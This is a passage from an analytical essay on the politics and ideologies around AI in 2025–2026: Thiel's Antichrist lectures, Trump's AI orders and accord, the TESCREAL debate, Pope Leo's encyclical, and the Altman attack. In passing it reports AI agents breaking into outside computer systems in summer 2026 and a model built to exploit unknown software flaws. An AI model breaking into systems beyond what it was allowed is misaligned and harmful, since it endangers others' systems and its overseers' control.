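Thiel now denounces Eliezer Yudkowsky, with whom he once started the Singularity Summit. In the autumn of 2025 Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist, the deceiver Christians traditionally expect before the end of the world. Smith (2025), in *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club*, reports that the nonprofit Acts 17 Collective organised them at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. The lectures were off the record, but journalists obtained recordings. Reason (2025) quotes him calling Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

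In Thiel's scenario, as described by Au-Yeung (2025), nuclear war, environmental disaster, engineered diseases and AI-guided killer robots threaten humanity. As people approach a last battle, a world government forms and promises peace and safety, but turns out to be totalitarian. Thiel adds that an earlier age might have expected the Antichrist to be a mad scientist, whereas today he would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". In Thiel's account, people who call for global limits on technology serve the Antichrist without knowing it.

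A person can share Thiel's fear of a world government without any theology, because nobody would be left outside it to resist. But even if the Antichrist will promise safety, people who promise safety, such as aircraft inspectors, don't necessarily work for him. Yudkowsky wants a treaty to halt one technology, not all science, and he favours research to make people more intelligent. The charge fits Bostrom a little better, because Bostrom has considered whether worldwide surveillance might be the only protection against some future weapons, though he did not simply recommend it.

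Thiel developed the theory in two essays written with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal *First Things*. The first, *Voyages to the End of the World*, starts from Francis Bacon and asks, "Will science summon or suppress the Antichrist?" The second appeared in July 2026, after Thiel had repeated the lectures in Rome. It draws on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who brings peace.

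Many theologians disliked Thiel's use of their texts. He emphasizes the *katechon*, Greek for "the one who restrains", which in the New Testament holds back a "man of lawlessness". The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro points out in Le Grand Continent that the word occurs only twice in the Bible, both times in one passage of Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. Later readers could identify almost anyone as the katechon. According to Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, the German jurist Carl Schmitt identified it with the Roman Empire, the medieval German emperors and the Third Reich.

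Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* objects that Thiel reinterprets the restraining force as bureaucracy and regulation, so that anyone who speeds up technology is resisting the Antichrist. But in Paul's letter the restrainer holds back evil, so a regulator who stopped a dangerous machine could claim that role at least as easily as an investor who built one.

Seen & Unseen cites the letters of John, where the spirit of the Antichrist is any spirit that does not acknowledge Jesus as Lord. That is a test of faith and has no bearing on technology policy. Solovyov's story uses the same test. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, recounts how an Orthodox elder asks the Antichrist what he personally believes about Christ, which exposes him though his plans for world peace do not.

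Not everyone objected. A writer for the Appia Institute thinks Catholic theologians should welcome the interest of someone as influential as Thiel, even if it makes them uncomfortable. But Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two papacies on technology, wrote in an essay quoted by Fortune (2026) that Thiel is "above all a political theologian". The Catholic universities initially linked to the Rome lectures later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

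Lichtenberg thinks Thiel's theology may well be sincere, but notes that the Antichrist he describes closely resembles the people who want to regulate his companies. Thiel opposed such regulation on political and economic grounds for decades before he gave religious ones, so his theology probably did not cause his opposition. It does make compromise harder, because someone who sees regulators as the Antichrist cannot sensibly negotiate with them over details such as the terms of an audit.

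Thiel's clearest link to government is Vice President JD Vance. Thiel financed Vance's Senate campaign, and Vance wrote in a 2026 memoir that Thiel helped bring him to the Catholic Church. But when Vance attacked AI regulation in Paris in February 2025, he argued that it might kill a young industry. Unlike Thiel, other Christians on the American right distrust AI as a false god.

### The race with China and the fight with the states

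On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order that companies test powerful models for safety and share the results with the government. David Sacks, an investor and co-host of the technology podcast *All-In*, was Trump's chief adviser on AI for the next 14 months. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) sums up Sacks's approach as moving fast, removing regulation and treating China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the main threat.

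In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Its more than 90 measures included removing rules that hindered AI, speeding up permits for data centres and selling American systems abroad. The plan also called for research on how to understand and control AI, and for government tests of advanced models for threats to national security. Rivalry with China explains this combination better than quasi-religious belief in technological progress does, since a country competing over AI has reasons both to develop it quickly and to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

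But rivalry does not explain the administration's decisions on computer chips. In the same month it agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of one AI chip to China, and in December Trump approved a more powerful one in return for a quarter of the revenue. Sacks had pushed for looser controls, arguing that Chinese companies that depended on American chips would be less likely to build a rival industry. He may have been right, but Nvidia would have wanted the sales even if he was wrong.

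The administration also tried to stop states from making their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order that set up a team of federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so in the spring of 2026 administration officials also urged Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills.

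On this point the accelerationists' own argument for many separate experiments favoured the states, because each state's laws would be a separate experiment. Business interest best explains the order, because a company that sells the same model everywhere would rather have one set of rules, or none. The White House also cited China, but it made that argument for nearly everything it did about AI.

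### Mythos and the postponed order

Sacks left his post in late March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of financial firms. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120, and by early May officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access.

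In Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, took this to mean that the accelerationists were losing influence. The cause was plainly a security scare. The administration had mocked such reviews under Biden but wanted them once a model arrived that could attack the government's computers. Sacks left before Mythos appeared, so his departure cannot have been a response to it, though his absence may have made the change of course easier.

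The government wanted to use AI as well as guard against it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists agreements made that May with eight AI companies to use their systems on the military's classified networks. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was trying to cut off Anthropic as a supply-chain risk because the company would not let it use the models for every lawful purpose.

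Officials drafted an order allowing companies to volunteer their most advanced models for security tests up to 90 days before release. Trump was to sign it on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony when some of the executives he had invited were already on their way. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all phoned him to object, according to press reports summarised in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks feared that the voluntary tests would in practice become a licensing requirement, and that a later president would make them compulsory. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China", and said he did not want to get in the way of that.

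On 2 June he signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, concluded in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that accelerationists "still rule the roost". They noted that most big developers already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department, so the order might change little.

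Newton wrote about two weeks before Trump called off the signing, and later events contradicted his view of who influenced the president. But his larger point held. The government had dropped safety testing in January 2025, yet in June 2026 it was asking for early access to models. The accelerationists had weakened that request but not prevented it.

It is less clear that accelerationism motivated them. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop advanced models, and a delay of up to three months would have been expensive for them. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had models to sell, and they had indicated that they supported the tests. Musk had feared AI for more than a decade, and by September he was again among the executives who wanted more government oversight, so his call to Trump is hard to explain by a belief that AI should advance as fast as possible. Sacks is the most likely of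 the three to have held that belief, though he also invests in technology.

404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues, by contrast, that Andreessen and his allies damaged their own cause by supporting Trump. Trump's tariffs raised the price of imported equipment, and his administration cut research grants and made it harder for skilled foreigners to work in the United States. Policies like these can hold back science and technology even if accelerationists win nearly every argument about AI regulation.

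### The accord and the midterms

The order did little to settle the matter. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the testing framework, which was still confidential (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, set off a national argument with his warnings about AI, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *Trump calls concerns over rogue AI a 'sick conspiracy'*, 2026).

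Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, says Trump was an accelerationist from the start, but the reasons he lists have little to do with Andreessen's philosophy. In Basu's account, AI gave Trump a race that America was winning, a rising stock market, enormous buildings, and rich men who competed for his attention. Trump had come to think of the boom as his own, so he took warnings about it as attacks on himself.

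Even so, two weeks later he gathered the heads of the leading companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact between the government and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", which means it cannot be enforced in court. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

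The summer's break-ins explain why Trump wanted an agreement, and the companies' interests largely explain its form. A convinced accelerationist would have seen no need for outside evaluators, and "risk management" is on Andreessen's list of enemy ideas. Rivalry with China still limited what Trump would consider. Within days he rejected calls to work with it on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But rivals can have good reasons to co-operate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties on nuclear weapons because each feared a war more than it wanted a few extra missiles.

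By then the industry was already preparing for Republicans to lose Congress, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026). Democrats won both houses on 3 November. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that opposes strict AI rules. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56 per cent said in an exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

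Gage warns that most of the candidates anti-industry groups helped to defeat were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, so nobody can say how much AI contributed to their defeats. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, agree that people did not vote on AI alone, but think it was connected to issues they did vote on, such as the economy and the feeling that government serves the rich. The ballot measures are better evidence because they were directly about data centres. They still don't show that voters rejected accelerationism, since a person can vote against a data centre because of its effect on her electricity bill and have no view about superintelligence.

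*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) explains that the new Congress can investigate the administration and block its nominees, but Trump can still veto its bills. Investors who wanted only access to power now have a reason to court Democrats, and Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that some technology leaders are planning a "dramatic shift in strategy". Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it will campaign again in 2028.

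## The charge that AI development is a religion, and the countercharge

People on both sides of the fight over AI policy accuse their opponents of belonging to a religion. Thiel made the accusation as a Christian. The best-known secular version treats accelerationists and people who fear AI as quarrelling members of one faith.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made this accusation in 2023, when they introduced the acronym TESCREAL. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* reports that they coined it while Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics. Gebru had helped lead Google's AI ethics team until a dispute with the company in 2020 over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost that faith and took up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole".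 Religion News Service reports that Torres wrote alongside some of the best-known transhumanists in the early 2010s and is now an "ardent apostate".

The acronym covers seven movements:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, a community of the 1990s that discussed AI, mind uploading and life on other planets when few other people took them seriously
- singularitarianism, the belief that the singularity would be good and that people should help to bring it about
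- cosmism, in the version of the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who expects people to merge with technology and so achieve most of what religions promise
- rationalism, the community around LessWrong, which tries to reason better about large questions
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres argue as follows:

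1. The seven movements share origins and members.
2. They share a hope of a posthuman future, in which people or their successors escape death and settle the universe.
3. This hope drives the race to build AGI.
4. The race harms people who are alive now and draws attention away from that harm.

The evidence that these movements shared members is good. Yudkowsky posted on the extropians' mailing list as a teenager, before he founded his institute and LessWrong. Nick Bostrom posted on the same list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and ran the Oxford institute where researchers developed much of longtermism. Goertzel, the cosmist, did more than almost anyone to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and was for a time research director at Yudkowsky's institute.

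Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They make this case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a prominent eugenicist. They think that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes survive in the later movements. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the extropians' list in 1996. The email is better evidence of this than Huxley's views, because Bostrom is a living member of these movements, but it is evidence only about him and perhaps his readers.

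Torres points to promises of immortality, an end to suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens" as the shared hope. People who die before these promises are fulfilled can have their bodies frozen, which Torres compares to the hope of resurrection. Sam Altman has funded longevity research and written that humans will be "the first species ever to design our own descendants".

Torres also links the bundle to the companies through money and people. Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky is one link. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and started work there in 2025. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". These links show that people in the movements helped to start and staff the companies.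 They explain less about the companies' later growth, because Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other investors paid for most of it in the hope of a return.

In 2023, Gebru and three of her co-authors on the disputed Google paper responded to a call for a pause in AI development by listing present harms, including the exploitation of workers, companies' taking of data without permission, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Those harms are real, but that does not show that warnings of extinction distract people from them. Experiments can test whether they do.

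Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because they know what it is for and what counts as a mistake. Nobody can list everything an AGI would have to do, so nobody can test it properly for safety. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks. This is a good reason for caution whatever the builders believe, and many of the AI safety researchers Gebru and Torres criticise share this worry.

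### Lazar's and Brennan's objections

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. The dates support him. The researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, already hoped to build machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence. Huxley popularised transhumanism a year later, and the other six movements, in the forms that Gebru and Torres mean, came decades after that. Much of the later work served other aims. American military agencies wanted translation and target recognition, Geoffrey Hinton wanted to understand the brain, and internet companies wanted to sell advertisements.

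Lazar added that few scholars have engaged seriously with the idea because Gebru and Torres attack their critics on social media. Torres replied that the term is new and more people are using it. Torres also said that whether the term is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a movement so powerful and so often racist gives people good reason to be upset. This defends the tone but does not supply the missing history.

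Ozy Brennan belongs to the rationalist and effective altruist communities and so has a stake in the argument. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, nonetheless starts with what the concept gets right. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would notice how much they agree on, such as voting and the right to criticise rulers. An outsider who hears Yudkowsky and Andreessen argue about AI could notice a similar set of shared assumptions:

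- Human minds are not special or unique.
- The future will become very strange very quickly.
- AI is one of the technologies that will matter most.
- Intelligences that descend from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

But people can argue within a set of assumptions without each accepting all of them. Brennan knows effective altruists who worry about AI but reject transhumanism, and notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. Brennan thinks Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven as a believer in all of them.

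Torres thinks the bundle is dangerous mainly because of what its ethics might justify. If trillions of future people matter as much as living ones, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk seems worth a great many deaths today. Brennan answers that philosophers in these movements usually treat that conclusion as a paradox to solve, and that hardly anyone acts on it. People who reorganise their lives around AI generally think the danger is large and close.

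Brennan therefore thinks the real disagreement is about facts. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in 1,000 from climate change and one in ten from AI. If each catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the expected number of deaths is about 8 million for climate change and 820 million for AI. Someone who accepts these figures will worry more about AI even if she gives no weight to future people, while someone who thinks AI poses no such risk will worry more about the climate. Brennan goes slightly too far in saying that philosophy hardly matters here, because longtermism still affects how much people should give up to reduce a risk they think is small.

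Brennan also told Religion News Service that it seems dishonest to group Andreessen with Yudkowsky. Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many people in AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal and end scarcity.

Torres replies that family members can fight viciously while sharing almost everything else, and calls the quarrel a "clash of eschatologies". In Torres's view, many effective altruists think the world is not yet ready for superintelligence and effective accelerationists think it is, but both want to spread through the galaxy. An early e/acc website said its writers had "no affinity for biological humans", which is strong evidence that they, at least, hoped for a posthuman future. Greg Epstein agrees with Torres and describes the quarrel as skirmishes between denominations. Even Brennan partly concedes the point,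 joking that Lutherans hate other kinds of Lutherans most.

The reply is consistent with a shared faith, but it makes that faith a weaker explanation of the race. If the same hope leads Yudkowsky to demand a worldwide ban and Verdon to demand haste, the hope alone cannot explain why companies are in a hurry. The reply also makes the thesis hard to refute. If agreement shows that people share a creed and disagreement shows that they belong to rival sects, nothing they say could count against the thesis. A better test would examine developers with no connection to the seven movements. The Chinese companies Baidu and DeepSeek also pursue AGI, and effective altruism has few followers in China.

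Torres's own forecast is also close to Yudkowsky's. Torres expects that even the best outcome of the AGI race would leave humanity "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated", and supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. Yudkowsky would still like a posthuman future if somebody could make it safe, whereas Torres would refuse it. This disagreement about the distant future is important, but it has little effect on what either of them wants governments to do about AI now.

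### Pope Leo's encyclical

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter to the whole Catholic Church. In its chapter on technology, he calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" and discusses transhumanism and posthumanism under the heading "Underlying narratives" (Leo XIV, 2026). He also discusses the "technocratic paradigm", Pope Francis's name for the habit of treating everything, including people, as material to control. In response to these narratives, he defends the value of human limits and says that the authentic "more than human" is found in grace, the help that Christians believe God gives freely.

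Leo therefore does not fault transhumanists for wanting to be more than they are, since Christians want that too, but he thinks they are looking for it in the wrong place. The chapter's final heading, "Two cities and two loves", comes from Augustine, who in the fifth century divided humanity into people who love God above all and people who love themselves above all. Leo objects to a religion of technology because he considers it false. Torres, who has left two faiths, is unlikely to want people to replace it with Christianity.

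Several of Leo's criticisms do not depend on religious faith. *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo’s warnings are dismissed* (Metz, 2026) quotes his warning that a technically advanced society that employs only a small fraction of its people would condemn many to "forced inactivity". Leo considers work "a requirement of the human condition" and a path to maturity, as well as a way to earn a living. If he is right, people would lose something even if machines supplied every good for free, and those who predict such abundance seldom say how they would replace what was lost.

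Leo also retold the story of the Tower of Babel, whose builders tried to reach heaven, as a warning to Silicon Valley. His most forceful claim, according to Metz, was that AI is not human. In Leo's view, it can imitate parts of human intelligence, but it does not "feel joy or pain" or know from within what love and responsibility mean. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a seven-minute speech at the presentation at Leo's invitation. He described finding evidence of introspection inside AI models, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief and unease".

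Leo and Olah may not have been contradicting each other, though Jeremy Nixon, the AGI House founder who compares AI to the Second Coming, thought they were. Leo denied that machines have feelings, while Olah reported states that functionally mirror them. A state functionally mirrors fear if it affects a system's behaviour as fear affects a person's, and a machine could have such a state without feeling anything. Still, Leo was more certain than the evidence allows, since nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine has feelings.

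The response in San Francisco was muted. Nixon told Metz that the letter read like the many policy documents that think tanks pass around, and that the Church could not have a position on AI "because they don't understand it". He and his friends discussed it that evening and agreed that it would change little in Silicon Valley. They wondered instead whether the Vatican might use AI to "create a New Jerusalem", the city that comes down from heaven at the end of the Book of Revelation. Metz drew his headline from a small circle unusually fond of religious language, but its talk of a New Jerusalem is a clear example of what Leo was criticising.

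Other readers split in ways that had little to do with belief in a machine god. David Sacks objected to more regulation and asked how anyone would stop governments from using such powers to censor and spy on citizens. Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey liked Leo's call to share patents, data and infrastructure widely. *The Grand Humbling*, from the pro-pope newsletter Letters from Leo, lists Interior Secretary Doug Burgum among the critics and JD Vance among the admirers, and criticizes the men who own the AI companies for keeping quiet. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long warned about AI, found central errors in the encyclical but agreed in *RTMH* that people can steer the technology and should not leave it purely to market incentives.

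### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Accelerationists counter that the people who warn about AI are the ones in a cult. Andreessen had said so since 2023, and in April 2026 he thought he had proof.

Early on 10 April, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair. Prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had a manifesto warning of human extinction from AI.

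The same day, Andreessen wrote on X that people who preach for an "apocalypse cult" bear "moral and legal responsibility" for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of the murderer and cult leader Charles Manson. Yudkowsky condemned the attack but partly blamed accelerationists for it.

The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the attack on Sam Altman's home the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. He reported that the suspect, Moreno-Gama, held six community roles in the online group of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. According to Tan, Moreno-Gama had recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book there and had written in December that it was "time to actually act". Tan also accused PauseAI of deleting the suspect's messages after the attack. PauseAI gave a different account in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed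 Sam Altman's home* (2026). It said that moderators had earlier warned him about an ambiguous message, and that after the attack one of them began deleting his posts as part of a routine ban but stopped on realising that investigators might need them. The group says it uses only peaceful methods, such as petitions.

Tan's other evidence fits his argument less well. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councillor's front door and left a note reading "No Data Centers". People oppose data centres for many reasons, and the note contains none of the ideas Tan blames. Nolan points out that a much broader hostility to AI had been growing for years over jobs, electricity bills and harm to teenagers. In an NBC News poll that March, 26 per cent of voters viewed AI positively and 46 per cent negatively.

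Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* describes a group that looks much more like a cult. The Zizians, followers of Ziz LaSota, grew out of the rationalist community, shared its fear of AI, and are linked to six deaths. Rationalists had warned one another about them for years before most of the killings. The dead included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent but no AI developers, so the group is clearer evidence that an extreme community can form around these ideas than that fear of AI leads to murder.

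Critics also argue that people who fear extinction should, by their own logic, turn to violence. The AI Daily Brief reports that these critics ask how someone who believes everyone is about to die can be content to write op-eds. They reason that larger harms could justify more extreme measures and that extinction is the largest harm, so people who believe in the danger but condemn violence must be insincere or inconsistent.

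Yudkowsky's answer, which Tan quotes, is that attacking a data centre would not work because nobody would feel safe from AI after reading that he had done it. Tan complains that this is strategy, not morality. But Yudkowsky had already given a moral reason in a 2008 essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He argued that people are very good at persuading themselves that a harmful act serves the greater good, so anyone who reaches that conclusion should distrust it. Brennan similarly argues that someone who thinks a genocide would prevent extinction is far more likely to be mistaken than right. Yudkowsky does call on governments to enforce a treaty by force, but even if the treaty is reckless, that differs from calling for private violence, as policing differs from vigilantism.

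The argument would also apply to Andreessen. He has written that slowing AI down can be a form of murder, and someone who accepted that premise could feel entitled to attack a regulator. Nobody sensible would hold him responsible for such an attack. Brennan makes a related point about the death threats Torres has received. If one person in 10,000 thinks threats are acceptable, critics will get threats, but it would be unfair to blame the other 9,999.

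### Coxon's resignation and the backlash

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic after three years as a researcher there. He told readers not to "underestimate the power of this technology" in posts that 100 million people saw within two days, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

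Hubinger's reply made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. Hubinger has worked on these dangers for years, once at Yudkowsky's institute, so his support was not fully independent. But whether a company has a plan to control its most powerful systems is a question of fact, and a company with one can publish it. In the following weeks Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed developing ways to pace the most advanced AI. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already done so in July.

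Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that campaigns for oversight of AI companies, studied the backlash in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, picked out dozens of accounts that were attacking AI safety, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". All nine were already in circulation before Coxon resigned, and they became much more common just afterwards.

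Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House, including those of Andreessen's firm, the campaign network Leading the Future and Sacks's podcast *All-In*. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston concludes that an industry campaign is supporting the backlash, and that the accusers fit the description of a paid influence operation as well as their targets do.

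Johnston's data support part of this, since they show who was posting and when. But thousands of annoyed people reacting separately would also produce a sudden jump after a thread that drew 173 million views. He looked for accounts that pushed the attack, so his sample cannot show what share of the whole debate they made up. He acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, that a few were on the left and regarded talk of danger as hype, and that AI safety groups have plenty of money too. Tan puts those groups' total spending on advocacy at more than $1 billion.

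### When "it is a religion" counts against a view

Torres looks to eugenics and Christianity for the origins of a belief, while Tan and Johnston look to financial interests. None of these origins can show that a belief is false, and rejecting a claim because of its origin is known as the *genetic fallacy*.

Many good ideas in science have suspicious origins. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed around 1930 that the universe had expanded from a tiny beginning. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like the biblical creation, and mockingly named it the "Big Bang". In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation from every part of the sky, which physicists had predicted from the theory, and most astronomers then accepted it. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem effective accelerationists cite, was a eugenicist, but his theorem is still correct. So Huxley's eugenics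 does not show that transhumanism is wrong, and an AI catastrophe is no less likely because it resembles the Last Judgement.

Origins do matter when people have little to go on except somebody's word. Most readers cannot inspect an AI model themselves, so they rely partly on what researchers believe. The value of a researcher's belief as evidence depends on how it responds to the facts. Let *D* mean that AI is dangerous and *B* that a certain researcher believes it is. By Bayes' rule,

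$$\frac{P(D\mid B)}{P(\text{not }D\mid B)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(B\mid D)}{P(B\mid \text{not }D)}$$

If a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, and the researcher is three times as likely to believe in the danger if it is real, then learning that the researcher believes in it should raise the reader's estimate to 25 per cent. If the researcher would believe in the danger either way, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent, because a dogmatic belief is not evidence for or against the view. Many believers who learned the view from one teacher are also much weaker evidence than the same number who reached it separately.

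This is a better complaint than "it is a religion", and it applies to any belief that people hold regardless of the evidence. In 1950 the philosopher Antony Flew made it against some religious believers with a story about two explorers who find a clearing in the jungle. One says a gardener tends it. They watch and see nobody, so he says the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds but still find nobody, so he says the gardener cannot be touched or smelled. The other finally asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener.

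In a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen put Flew's question to people who fear AI, asking what would falsify their hypothesis and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The question is fair, and harder for them to answer than for most forecasters. If Yudkowsky is right, the observation that would settle the matter is the death of everyone, and until then he can always say that existing systems are too weak to take over. Forecasts of nuclear war have the same problem, and nobody calls them a religion because of it. But the problem does mean that people have to judge Yudkowsky's view by what it predicts will happen before then.

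Yudkowsky himself explained how to do this in 2007. If an observation would make someone more confident, its absence must make them less confident. Suppose a person is 50 per cent sure that AI is dangerous and thinks it as likely as not that AI agents will break into outside computers this year. If break-ins would raise her confidence to 60 per cent, a year without them must lower it to 40, because the average of the two must equal her current confidence. Someone who would have treated the break-ins of summer 2026 as proof of danger, and a summer without them as proof that the agents were waiting for a better opportunity, was not learning from the evidence.

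Language models put the views of Yudkowsky's camp to the test. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could judge everyday moral questions much as people do, and took this as evidence that giving machines human values was easier than Yudkowsky's institute had suggested. Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. His older writings do contain that distinction, so he didn't invent it as an excuse. But someone who gives such an answer should also be able to name a result that would have reassured him. In his favour, Yudkowsky was once argued out of the belief he had planned his life around, which rarely happens to dogmatists.

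Tan says that organisations whose funding depends on fear of extinction will never publish good news. METR, an evaluator of AI systems and a target of the September backlash, draws much of its support from people worried about extinction. In July 2025 it published an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish their work when they used AI tools, although most people in the field expected a speed-up. A group that wanted only to alarm its donors would not have published that result.

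Accelerationists' claims can be tested against evidence too. In the same 2023 essay, Andreessen wrote that AI has no goals and will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He could say that the agents which broke into outside systems were only carrying out tasks that people had set them, and he might be right. But a toaster can't break into another company's computers, and it would be reasonable to ask what an AI system would have to do before he thought it differed from a toaster in a way that mattered. Some people who once dismissed the danger have changed their minds in response to evidence. For example, officials who had mocked safety tests under Biden wanted them when Mythos appeared. Andreessen asked his opponents what would prove them wrong, but in the manifesto he published four months later, he named no observation that would make him want AI to slow down.

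## Whether such beliefs make AI development faster or less careful

A belief can be dogmatic without changing anything its holder does. The claim that faith in technology speeds up AI, or makes developers careless, needs three premises:

1. People who decide how companies build AI hold the belief.
2. The belief gives them a reason to hurry or take risks. It might make the prize look bigger, make delay look futile, or make doubt look disloyal.
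3. They act on that reason in decisions that money and rivalry would otherwise have settled differently.

Many quotations show that some people in the industry hold such beliefs, but it is much harder to show that a company would have acted differently without those beliefs. Outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory rushed out a model to hasten a future paradise or to beat a competitor. They can still work out whether the belief would give a sensible person a reason to hurry.

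### What a bigger prize justifies

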